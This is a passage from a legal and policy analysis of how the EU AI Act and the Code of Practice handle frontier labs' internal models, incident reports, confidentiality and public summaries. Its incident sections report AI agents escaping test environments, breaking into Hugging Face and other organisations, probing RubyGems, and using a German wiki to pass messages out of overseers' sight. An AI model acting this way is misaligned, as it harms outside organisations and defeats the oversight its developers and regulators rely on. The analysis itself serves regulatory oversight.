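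A lab could still invoke Article 2(6), which exempts models and systems that a company builds and uses only for scientific research. Recital 25, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, separately covers "product-oriented" research, which is exempt only until the resulting model or system enters service or reaches the market. The Act defines neither kind of research, so Pistillo borrows a distinction from REACH, the EU's chemicals law. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in small quantities and controlled conditions, while product-oriented research aims to develop products or improve production. By analogy, training a model with a deliberate flaw to study deception would be scientific research, but using a model to improve the training of the next commercial model would not.

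He admits that the analogy is imperfect. Some pure science, such as the work at the Large Hadron Collider, is enormous in scale. The EU's data protection law also defines scientific research much more broadly, to include technological development and privately funded work, and a lab would surely prefer that definition.

The wider reading has two other weaknesses. First, the rule about building a model into a system appears in a recital, and recitals can help interpret the Act's articles but cannot override them. Pistillo relies on that principle himself when he rejects a broader research exemption suggested by another recital. Second, if Northlight let only its Californian staff use N4, it would not be supplying the system for its own use in the Union. Pistillo suggests the Act might still apply if European colleagues used the system's output, but the provision on output concerns AI systems,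 whereas the duties to notify and to assess systemic risk concern models.

On balance, the wider reading is better for a model that a lab's European staff use every day to run its business. It is much less secure for a model that does research only in the United States, which is the more worrying case for anyone who expects capabilities to improve quickly. The Commission's guidance does not settle the matter, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

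If internal use counts as placing a model on the market, the Model Report is due earlier, when that use begins. Northlight would then owe its report on N4 on 2 November instead of 19 January.

### The dispute over escaped agents

On 14 October 2026, Euronews reported in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations during testing. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). He called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as putting an agent into service.

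An unnamed Commission official offered a compromise position, telling Euronews that "we won't enforce in the testing phase" but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bot Mutiny reports that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

Scannell's reading fits the text better, though the comparison makes good policy sense. Putting a system into service means supplying it for its intended purpose, and no lab intends its agent to break out. Placing a model on the market means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, which fits an escape even less well. Pistillo, who generally argues for a wide reading, also accepts that research and testing before any deployment arguably fall outside the Act. The Commission would have had a stronger case against a lab that was already using an unreleased model in its European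 offices.

A different argument had emerged by December. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that people familiar with the matter had told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The same people expected formal investigations to open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies to its questions.

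This argument is more promising because it does not depend on counting an escape as a release. Providers must assess systemic risks that stem from a model's development as well as from its release and use. If the lifecycle begins with pre-training, a lab that tests a new version of a released model is testing something already on the market, so the exemption for testing before release may not apply. The exemption remains a serious obstacle to the argument when the model is entirely new.

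The Commission has already asked the labs about more than the official said it would enforce. According to Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, it asked whether models run in environments the models cannot break out of. That question is about testing and is worth asking before anything goes wrong. But on the official's account, the Act would not become enforceable against a lab whose model became much more capable and stayed safely inside its test environment.

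### Why crossing the threshold no longer marks a jump

The Article 52 notification is therefore the only document about a particular model that the AI Office can expect before a lab starts using the model. The notification depends on training computation, which is a poorer guide to capability every year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^25 operations to train today would take about 1.7 × 10^24 in a year and 2.8 × 10^23 in two. The last figure is not far above the 10^23 operations at which a model normally counts as general-purpose.

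Frontier models still cross the threshold because labs have used most of these gains to build better models rather than to reduce training compute. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. He added that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training.

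The AI Office therefore learns little from a notification about how a new model compares with earlier ones. GPT-4 had already crossed the threshold in 2023. If training efficiency improved sixfold each year for three years, a 2026 model trained with the same computation as GPT-4 could perform as though it had used about 200 times as much, but an official comparing the two totals would see no difference. The true rate is uncertain, but even a threefold yearly gain would make it equivalent to 27 times as much computation.

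A large advance could also come from a model below the compute threshold. The lab would not have to notify the Commission, which would have to find out some other way. Only the lab can reliably report a model's total training compute. Outside estimates would be a poor guide, since Kaplan says that those for Claude models have typically been too high.

Lowering the threshold would cover more models, most of them unremarkable, without making a jump in capabilities any easier to spot. The lighter tests that signatories already run during development would be a much better signal. Under the current Code, a lab can keep the scores from these tests to itself until it releases the model. If labs had to tell the AI Office whenever an unreleased model scored far above its predecessor, officials could learn of a jump within days.

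## What do the labs' incident reports tell Brussels?

The AI Office can learn about an unreleased model from a serious incident report before any Model Report is due, because the deadline for reporting an incident runs from the event, not from release. This mattered in 2026, when models from several labs got into outside organisations' systems. OpenAI formally reported the most serious known case. Outside researchers uncovered two others, and in November the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

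### What the Code requires after an incident

The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but doesn't specify a number of days. Commitment 9 of the Code does, counting from when a signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to trigger the duty to report.

| What the model's involvement led to, directly or indirectly | First report due within |
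|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the copying of model weights out of the lab | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

A death has a longer deadline than a cyberattack, which looks odd, but officials may still be able to stop an attack from spreading.

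The first report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved, the lab's response so far, and any action the lab recommends the authorities take. Until the incident is resolved, the lab must send an update at least every four weeks. A final report is due within 60 days of resolution.

A lab can leave the most informative part of its incident reporting, the root-cause analysis, out of its first report. The Code's Safety and Security chapter requires this analysis to describe the model's outputs, the inputs that contributed to them and any safeguards that failed or that the model got around. Suppose a lab learns on 1 March that its model has broken into a supplier's network, and resolves the matter on 1 June. The AI Office should hear of the break-in by 6 March, but might not receive a full explanation until 31 July. By then, a lab that releases models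 every few months could have replaced the model involved.

The Code tries to make labs more willing to report incidents early. Its recitals state that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and a lab that lacks some of the required information can say so and report anyway. The recitals also note that evidence may be lost or overwritten by the time a lab notices a problem, so signatories must have record-keeping in place beforehand.

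### What counts as serious

Under the Act's definition, which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes, a failure or other event involving an AI system is serious if it causes one of four kinds of harm, whether directly or indirectly. These are death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The list does not include serious cybersecurity breaches, the Code's other category.

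The Code can't resolve this with its own definitions, because under its glossary the Act's definitions prevail over any competing interpretation. A lab could therefore argue that it must report a cyberattack only if the attack also caused one of the harms listed in the Act. The Commission's guidelines do count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but they aren't binding, as Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script*.

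The argument that a cyberattack counts only if it causes one of the harms listed in the Act is weak for a signatory. The Code lists cyberattacks separately from those harms and gives them their own deadline, which would make little sense under that reading. A signatory that ignored the deadline would also struggle to use the Code as proof of compliance. Meta, which hasn't signed, could rely on the Act's shorter list with more confidence.

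Near misses fall below the reporting threshold on either version. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) treat an incident as an event that did or could have caused harm, but the Act covers only events that did. Under the Code, a lab must take near misses into account when it identifies risks, and a near miss may oblige the lab to reassess its Framework or update a Model Report. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, likens this to a second tier of record-keeping beneath the reporting duty. The AI Office would normally hear of a near miss only if the lab decided that it undermined the case for acceptable risk, or if the lab linked it to an incident it was reporting anyway.

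That fits poorly with the Commission's own account of what such reports are for. Its draft guidance on a parallel duty for high-risk AI systems puts early identification of harmful patterns first among the purposes of reporting (European Commission, 2025). An authority would most want to see a pattern of near misses early, because nobody has been hurt yet.

### The incidents of 2026

Four cases show how the duty has worked so far.

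| Incident | Who made it public | What the AI Office received |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents breach Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face; OpenAI then identified its own models | An incident report |
| OpenAI's agents target RubyGems, May | Outside researchers, in September | No formal report |
| OpenAI's agents use a German-language wiki as a message board, spring | Outside researchers, in September | Accounts conflict |
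| An Anthropic model gains access to three organisations | Anthropic, in July | Documents handed over voluntarily; no formal report publicly confirmed |

Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure. The system had reached some internal datasets and service credentials, and Hugging Face did not yet know whose it was, according to HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026). On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face to look for answers to a security test, according to Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing*. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful, unreleased model.

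OpenAI notified the AI Office of this breach. It knew by 21 July that its models were involved, so the Code's five-day limit would have expired no later than 26 July. California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Only the European duty therefore led to a report, but the AI Office found OpenAI's disclosures insufficient and followed up with formal questions.

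The facts are less clear in the case of RubyGems, an online registry from which programmers download software. On 11 September independent security researchers published evidence that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May, including by trying to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit flaws. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI but had received no formal report (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

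The Act may not have required that missing report, although Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, says it did. If OpenAI's account is right, there was nothing to report. If the researchers are right, the agents attempted a cyberattack, which might fall under the Code's five-day deadline but would be only a near miss under the Act unless it did serious damage. The AI Office needs the facts to decide whether a report was due, but it is supposed to get those facts from the report.

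No one has shown that the wiki incident did much harm, but it went on for a long time. OpenAI's agents occupied a dormant German-language site in the spring and used it to pass messages to one another. *OpenAI reagiert auf „Wiki Incident“ und kündigt neue KI-Regeln an* (Hesse, 2026) reports that at times they created about 400 pages a day while an administrator deleted about 100. *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* (Stan, 2026) reports that two researchers found the activity by searching the open web. OpenAI acknowledged it on 5 September, after knowing about it for weeks.

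News reports conflict on whether OpenAI told the AI Office. According to a Reuters story summarised in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Files EU Report After AI Agents Hijacked German Website* (2026), Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed on 7 September that the Commission had received an incident report on the German site. Eleven days later Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the case. Reuters is more likely to be right because it cites a named official on that particular report, but Euractiv had also been speaking to the Commission. Even if OpenAI did file a report, outsiders cannot tell whether it did so before or after the researchers published, because Regnier would not say when the report arrived.

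Regnier warned labs that incident reports are "not just a tick-box", as The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* quotes him. He wanted labs to be precise about the measures they planned to take. The Commission had already published a reporting template in November 2025, so labs had guidance on what to send.

After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic reviewed its own records and announced that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during security tests. It blamed weaknesses in a third party's testing environment. Constantin reported that both labs had voluntarily given the AI Office documents before the Office sent formal requests. This shows that Anthropic was cooperating, but a voluntary handover is different from an incident report, which has a deadline, required contents and compulsory updates.

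Other incidents suggest that labs differ in how quickly they tell the people affected, and that the same lab can be quicker in some cases than in others. Google said nothing publicly about a Gemini model hacking three companies until *The Wall Street Journal* asked nearly two months later, according to Fischer and Presta. OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached the government's Medicare statistics portal, and sent the news to a general public inbox. It later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. By contrast, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how Anthropic itself told the US government that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website.

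The Future of Life Institute's November 2025 review, *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications*, found no information on any framework at OpenAI for reporting serious incidents. In September 2026, OpenAI announced such a framework, intended to speed up disclosure, and revealed several more cases in which its models had taken unexpected actions.

### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face breach?

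Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Hugging Face breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta cite the same article for the view that the Act arguably would not cover the breach at all. That is the opposite of the article's position on the breach, though their doubt is reasonable.

The Act's list of harms alone does not settle whether the intrusion qualifies. Nobody died or fell ill. Hugging Face is very important to AI developers, but it is hard to call it critical infrastructure, and it contained the intrusion. Exposure of personal data might qualify, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. When Hugging Face announced the breach, it was still checking whether customers' or partners' data had been affected. Compromised servers and stolen credentials might also amount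 to serious harm to property, but the Act does not specify how far "property" extends to digital systems.

The Code makes it much easier to argue that OpenAI had to report the breach. OpenAI has signed the Code, the breach was plainly a cyberattack, and the Commission's guidelines support treating it as serious. Reporting was also prudent because Hugging Face had already disclosed the breach publicly and called in the police.

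A second obstacle is the Act's exemption for testing before release. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that this exemption probably puts the breach outside the reporting duty. But GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, was already on sale in Europe, as DIGITAL SME's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* notes, so the exemption is harder to invoke for at least that model.

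With a few changes to the facts, a lab could have kept this incident to itself. If only the unreleased model had taken part, and it had read no personal data and left the servers as it found them, the lab could have invoked the testing exemption and denied that any harm on the Act's list had occurred. A signatory would still have had to justify not reporting under the Code's five-day deadline for cyberattacks, but a non-signatory would not. The model would have shown the same skill at breaking in. Bastians and Herbosch are therefore right to worry about the next case, because the Act's test is what the model damaged, and that depends partly on what happened to be on the server.

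### What incident reports reveal about capabilities

An incident report can be better evidence of capability than a benchmark score, because a lab's test environment may be easier or harder than the real world, and it is difficult to know which until a model gets out. The models that broke into Hugging Face found previously unknown software flaws and used them against a real company that was defending itself. The root-cause analysis should also help officials separate what a model can do from what it tends to do, since a model may have had a skill for months before using it without permission.

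The report must also identify the model involved. If the model is unreleased, AI Office staff might learn from its behavior that it is considerably stronger than the lab's public products. In the Hugging Face case, they could also have learned this from OpenAI's public statement.

Counts of incidents are much less useful. A rise could mean that models have become more capable, or that labs are running more agents, containing them less carefully or looking harder for incidents. To interpret a count, an official needs to know how many runs produced it. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, included this number in its own incident report in August. Agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, according to Mondaq's *AI Round Up August 2026* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol for two, but the institute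 had tested Sol with its safety filters on, so the gap is weak evidence of which model was more capable. Commitment 9 does not expressly require labs to supply the number of runs or a comparison of test conditions.

Detection is the other weakness. The Code's deadlines start when a lab becomes aware of its model's involvement, so they never start for an incident that nobody notices. Signatories must search media reports, social media and incident databases for signs of serious incidents, and tell users and other companies how to report them. Hennis points out that the Code's suggested monitoring methods include watching public forums, where anyone who looked could see the wiki activity. In November the Commission asked the labs about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. If those reports are right, a lab could record fewer incidents as its models become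 more capable.

OpenAI chose to let METR investigate the Hugging Face breach, but GovAI notes that the EU's rules do not require an outside investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other labs. GovAI recommends both, along with compulsory reporting of near misses and of incidents during training, testing and internal use. Those changes would give the AI Office a far better record of how often models escape their controls, but a lab whose automated AI research went as planned would still have no incident to report.

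## Who inside the EU may see what the labs send?

Within the EU, only AI Office staff routinely receive Frameworks and Model Reports. A few outside experts can read a lab's documents for a particular task. National governments, members of the European Parliament and the public have no general right to see them. One journalist tried for more than two and a half years to get a similar report by a social media company from the Commission, without success.

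### The duty of confidentiality

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps to apply the Act to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information, including source code, along with public and national security and the conduct of investigations. A recital to the Code extends this protection to everything a signatory sends the AI Office under the Safety and Security chapter. That does not necessarily make every sentence of a Model Report secret, because the article protects particular interests, and disclosing some sentences would threaten none of them.

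Officials may request only the data they strictly need to assess risks and use their powers. They must protect it with adequate cybersecurity and delete it once they no longer need it for its original purpose. Deletion could hinder early warning, since officials can spot a sudden gain in capability only by comparing new reports with earlier ones. The AI Office could reasonably argue that it needs the report on N4, a model from the fictional lab Northlight, for as long as it supervises the lab's later models, but Article 78 sets no fixed period.

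Individual officials also owe a duty of professional secrecy under Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The duty continues after they leave, so an official who joined a rival lab could not lawfully share Northlight's plans with it.

The Commission can still exchange information and issue warnings, because Article 78(4) preserves its rights and duties to do so. The AI Office could therefore probably tell national governments that a risk had risen without giving them the underlying report. But Article 78(4) only preserves powers that exist elsewhere in EU law, and it does not specify when the Commission must use them.

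### What national security law can remove

The national security exception covers only redactions that the law requires, so a lab could not remove a passage from its Model Report merely because an American agency would prefer it. However, Measure 7.7 does not require the lab to name the law or describe what it removed, so AI Office staff may be unable to judge whether a redaction was justified.

Classified information is the most obvious case for an American lab. Suppose Northlight is American and has tested N4's knowledge of nuclear weapons with the US Department of Energy. Some of the questions, answers and scores could be classified, and Northlight could commit a crime by sending them to Brussels. The AI Office would then not see some of the evidence on one of the four specified risks, probably the evidence about the most dangerous knowledge. Northlight might also have to withhold results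 on cyberattacks if an intelligence agency had helped with the tests, and part of its description of how people use the model if some users work for the military. Export controls are a less clear case. They restrict transfers of technical data partly for national security reasons, so a cautious lawyer might advise Northlight to redact details of a new architecture.

The national security exception is less likely to apply to forecasts. A private company's estimate of how fast its research is going would not normally be classified, though that could change if the US government treated automated AI research as a military matter. The estimate of when a lab will pass its highest risk tier is also in the Framework, and Measure 1.4 requires unredacted access to that document with no exception for national security. For incident reports, the Code allows only the redactions that EU law requires. No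 company would break American criminal law to keep a voluntary commitment, but a lab that redacted its Framework or an incident report to comply with American law would be departing from the Code's wording.

### Who can read a Model Report

Two European Commission regulations set out much of the detail. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) governs the Scientific Panel, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) covers the evaluation of models and proceedings that may end in a fine.

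| Reader | Access to a lab's documents | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office staff | The full Model Report, minus any national security redactions | Measure 7.7 of the Code |
| Scientific Panel | A rapporteur and contributors, for one task and a limited time, if the AI Office agrees | Regulation 2025/454 |
| Experts the Commission appoints to evaluate a model | Sensitive information they receive for the evaluation | Regulation 2026/1755 |
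| National authorities | Some incident reports; basic model documentation on request; no right found to the Model Report | Commitment 9 and the Transparency chapter |
| AI Board | Information about some of the AI Office's decisions; no right found to the Model Report | Regulation 2025/454 |
| European Parliament | None found | None in Article 78, the Code or the two regulations |

Article 78 names the Commission as a whole, so it does not by itself prevent the AI Office from sharing a report with other Commission departments, such as the trade department. Staff there would have the same duty of confidentiality.

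The Scientific Panel has 60 members, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, but they do not automatically see what the labs send. An expert who wants documents from a lab must be the appointed rapporteur for a task and have the support of a third of the panel, or 20 members. The rapporteur must then show that the task is impossible without the documents and that the request is no broader than necessary. The AI Office has two weeks to decide, starting when it considers the request complete, and can refuse if it foresees a risk to data security. These rules cover documents that the Commission requests on the panel's behalf, and they contain no separate procedure for Model Reports already in the AI Office's files.

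If the AI Office agrees, only the rapporteur and the contributors, normally two, may read the documents. But the panel needs a majority of its members to send the AI Office a formal alert about a systemic risk, so thirty-one experts might have to vote for an alert based on evidence that only three of them had been allowed to read.

The Commission can also appoint outside experts to evaluate a model, under rules that the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) dates to 10 August 2026. These experts must accept the same confidentiality duties as officials and maintain their own security protocols. When judging their independence, the Commission considers any contracts they have had with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months.

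Outside lawyers and experts working for a rival lab may also be able to read a lab's Model Report. Once the Commission sends a lab preliminary findings that it has broken the rules, the lab can ask for access to the case file. The Commission must then normally let a few named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts read the whole file unredacted, though it can withhold a document in exceptional circumstances. If the file included a competitor's Model Report for comparison, these advisers could read it but could not pass it on to their client.

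National authorities learn more about incidents than about capabilities. Signatories send them incident reports "as applicable". An authority checking a high-risk AI system built on another company's model can also obtain the standard documentation form through the AI Office, but the form does not cover when the lab expects its models to pass a danger level. The Transparency chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice* (2025) also applies Article 78's confidentiality duties to these recipients.

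The AI Board is told mainly about procedure. The AI Office reports to the Board on the Scientific Panel's requests for documents and must inform it before acting on one of the panel's alerts. Through the Board, national governments could therefore learn that the panel was concerned without seeing the documents that caused the concern.

Members of the European Parliament depend largely on what the Commission and the labs choose to tell them. When they invited Anthropic to discuss the cyber risks of its Mythos model, the company declined, reportedly because of the short notice, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

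### Asking for a report under the access-to-documents law

Regulation 1049/2001 lets EU citizens and residents ask for documents that an EU institution holds, including those it has received from companies. A journalist could use it to request Northlight's report on N4. Under the European Commission's rules, officials have 15 working days to answer and can take another 15 for complex requests. If they refuse, the journalist can ask the Commission to reconsider and then either sue in the EU's General Court or complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration but cannot overrule the Commission.

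The Commission would probably rely on the exceptions for commercial interests and for the purpose of investigations. Neither applies when there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The exception for public security has no such limit, so if releasing a passage on biological weapons would endanger the public, the Commission could withhold it without weighing the benefits of openness.

Since December 2024, the Commission's rules have also let officials presume that releasing certain kinds of documents would do harm, without examining each one. The list includes documents from procedures under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and from "comparable administrative procedures". It does not name the AI Act, but the Commission would very likely argue that supervising AI labs is comparable. Privacy International's *How New EU Access to Documents Rules Can Reduce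 Transparency* objects that no court had approved such a presumption for the Digital Services Act when the Commission adopted the rule. Agence Europe's *NGO ClientEarth has filed complaint against European Commission* (2025) reports that ClientEarth, an environmental group, filed a complaint against the rules in February 2025.

The journalist would have to prove an overriding public interest to overcome the presumption. *Judgment of the General Court* (2026), in the EU case *Batchelor v Commission*, shows how hard that is. A lawyer who had represented TikTok's owner, ByteDance, wanted internal documents about the Commission's decision to place the company under stricter competition rules. The court held that an applicant must point to specific circumstances and show precisely how releasing the requested documents would serve the public. General appeals to transparency are not enough, and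 they carry less weight when the Commission is supervising a company than when it is making laws. The court upheld the Commission's refusal because of a pending lawsuit, so it did not rule on the exception for investigations.

A request for N4's report on the ground that people deserve to know about AI risks would therefore fail. A researcher would have a better chance by asking only for Northlight's forecast dates and showing that a particular public decision, such as a vote on emergency funding for hospitals' cyberdefences, depended on them. Even then, the researcher would have to argue that the dates mattered without having seen them. The Commission would also refuse a request for a table of every lab's forecasts, because it rejects requests that would require it to compile information from several documents.

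The closest precedent concerns the social media platform X. In September 2023, *X's DSA risk assessment* (Fanta, 2023) requested the company's first risk report under the Digital Services Act, comparing it to a restaurant's health inspection report, which customers have an obvious interest in reading. The Commission refused and confirmed its refusal in June 2024. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* (2026) found maladministration because officials had relied on a general presumption against disclosure without assessing the report itself. It also rejected the Commission's claim that the interest in scrutinising a platform's compliance is a private one. The Commission did not accept the Ombudsman's recommendation, and the case closed in May 2026. By then, X had published a redacted version of the report, as the law required.

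An applicant seeking a Model Report would have a weaker case than Fanta. The Ombudsman's main argument was that platforms must publish their risk reports, so they cannot expect everything in them to stay secret. Signatories of the Code publish only summaries, and only in some cases. Her finding that officials must assess a document themselves, rather than simply defer to the company that wrote it, would apply more readily to Model Reports.

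Requests for less sensitive papers on AI policy have been more successful, though slow. In December 2025 a researcher asked the AI Office for documents on the drafting of the Code. According to the correspondence on AsktheEU, a website for such requests, the Commission missed its extended deadline and then proposed a limit of 15 documents, although there were 354 feedback forms on the first draft alone. It eventually sent several batches of files. AsktheEU's *AI Act presentation* (2025) shows that the Commission also released a presentation the AI Office had given to a parliamentary working group. In an earlier case about the proposal for the AI Act, the Commission found 14 documents and withheld only two entirely, according to the European Ombudsman. None of these requests was for a Framework or a Model Report, and no published request for one appears to exist.

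### Does secrecy make the reports better?

Some of what labs send should stay confidential. A Model Report may contain details that would help competitors, such as an architecture that was expensive to develop, or help attackers, such as how a filter recognises questions about biological weapons. These risks justify removing passages, but not withholding whole reports. For example, publishing an estimate that Northlight has a 50% chance of passing its highest AI research tier by July would not help an attacker.

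What the labs send might still have commercial value, and companies tend to claim too much secrecy. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warned that firms could obstruct the AI Act's transparency duties by claiming that the basic workings of a system are secret. Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, argue that companies should have to justify their claims and that a public authority should decide what counts as a trade secret. They draw on *CK v Dun & Bradstreet*, a data protection case in which the EU's Court of Justice rejected blanket claims of secrecy and required a case-by-case assessment.

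Margoni and King write mainly about the training-data summaries that labs must publish, so their argument applies less directly to documents the public has no right to read. The procedure would still suit Model Reports. The Commission already has a similar one for formal proceedings against a lab. It can make the company justify each claim of secrecy, and it can disclose information when an overriding interest justifies it.

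The argument from candour is harder to answer. In the X case, the Commission maintained that disclosure could undermine the purpose of risk reporting and its own dialogue with the platform. The Ombudsman replied that platforms have a legal duty to cooperate and face fines if they don't. That is a good answer for test results, which a lab either hands over or doesn't, but a poor one for the forward-looking entries in a Model Report, where a vague answer might comply and so avoid a fine. If Northlight expected journalists to read its entry, its lawyers would insist on the vague version. Secrecy is therefore most useful for these entries, which are also the ones outsiders most want to see.

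However, confidentiality does not guarantee candour, because a lab may also fear that the regulator will use a frank report as evidence against it. The AI Office found OpenAI's disclosures about the Hugging Face breach insufficient, even though the Office had to keep confidential information to itself. Outsiders cannot compare the reports with what labs publish, so they cannot check whether the reports are franker.

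The same problem makes it hard to hold the AI Office to account. If Northlight reported in January that its models would soon run most of its research and officials did nothing, no one outside would know they had been warned. The courts and the Ombudsman can still review the Commission's work, and the Ombudsman inspected X's confidential report during her inquiry. But such reviews usually start with a complaint, and the complainant would have to suspect a problem in a document they had never seen.

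## What does the public get to read?

Anyone who cannot get a Framework or a Model Report from the Commission must rely on what the lab publishes. The Code covers public disclosure in one paragraph, Measure 10.2, under which signatories publish summaries "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". Most leading labs were publishing safety documents before the Code existed, so the Measure matters mainly for what it adds to that practice.

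### What Measure 10.2 requires

The Measure does not specify who decides whether publication is necessary. The signatory has to publish, so in practice it decides first. The AI Office can disagree when it checks whether the signatory has kept its commitments, but by then the model may have been on the market for months. A signatory that publishes nothing does not have to tell the public why. It might have to tell the AI Office if asked, since signatories must keep track of key decisions in their risk assessment and mitigation.

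The Measure also leaves open who needs the information. It makes sense to include everyone who helps to assess or reduce the risks, such as academic researchers, companies that build on the model and the people who defend hospitals against cyberattacks. A lab could argue that nobody else needs to read anything because it has assessed the risks itself and sent the full report to the AI Office, but that reading would leave the Measure with almost no effect. In the recitals drafted by Samwald and colleagues, signatories accept the importance of engaging civil society and academia in understanding what models do. The exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models also supports the broader reading, because there would be little reason to exempt them if labs rarely had to publish anything about other models. A lab that releases its most capable model yet should therefore normally publish a summary.

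That summary can contain little detail. A Model Report summary must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the safeguards, but the Measure sets no minimum content for a Framework summary. The lab may remove sensitive commercial information and anything whose publication would weaken its safeguards.

In its confidential report on N4, the fictional lab Northlight gives a 50% chance that its next model, N5, will pass its highest AI research tier by July. Its public summary might cover loss of control like this:

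> We assessed whether N4 could escape human control and found the risk acceptable. N4 has not reached our next risk tier. Our safeguards include monitoring, limits on access and human review of important code changes.

Every sentence in the passage could be true, and it includes both a result and a list of safeguards. But it omits the forecast, and a reader can't tell that Northlight made one. Black bars in a redacted document show where text was removed. A summary is expected to be shorter than the original, so readers can't tell that something was removed unless the lab says so, which the Measure does not require.

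A lab does not have to publish a summary for a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer". It can withhold its Framework summary only if all its models qualify, which is unlikely for a frontier lab. The lab must justify a model's status to the AI Office but does not have to tell the public when it relies on the exemption. If no summary appears, outsiders cannot tell whether the model was exempt, the lab thought publication unnecessary, or the lab has just not published it yet, since the Measure sets no deadline.

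### How the drafters weakened it

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) made publication close to automatic. Publication became conditional three months later, and the final text narrowed it again.

| | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When labs publish | In every case | Where necessary to assess and mitigate systemic risk | "If and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate it |
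| What they publish | Frameworks, and Model Reports or similar documents such as system cards | Frameworks, and Model Reports or summaries covering methods, results, reasons for release and safeguards | Summaries of both; for Model Reports, results and safeguards |
| Commercial secrets | Removable if the harm from disclosure is out of proportion to the benefit to society | Same test | Removable if sensitive |
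| Suggested deadline | Model Reports within 5 days of release; Frameworks within 15 working days of the AI Office receiving them | No fixed number of days | None |
| Exemption for similarly safe models | None | None | Yes |

After providers objected that publishing Model Reports was too burdensome and went beyond the AI Act, the second draft let them remove commercial secrets and use system cards instead. Its deadlines were only "potential" performance indicators, and the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped such indicators. In a note to the *Third Draft*, the drafters acknowledged that publication was already common in the industry, but they made it conditional to bring the commitment closer to the Act.

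Article 55 requires labs to assess and mitigate systemic risks but does not require them to publish their assessments, so the drafters could justify a duty to publish only as a means to those ends. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025), a commentary on the third draft, nevertheless objected that the draft reduced transparency requirements overall, to the disadvantage of smaller organisations.

The later change to the rule on commercial secrets may matter more for early warning. Under the two earlier drafts, a lab would have had to weigh its commercial interest against the benefit to society. Northlight would have struggled to justify withholding its forecast, because many people outside the company could use the dates to prepare. Under the final text, Northlight only has to show that the forecast is commercially sensitive.

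### What the labs have published

OpenAI presents its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the "publicly available summary" of its Framework under the Code, so this is clearly the document meant to satisfy Measure 10.2. The company also promises to publish material changes and its reasons for them within 30 days, a deadline the Code does not set.

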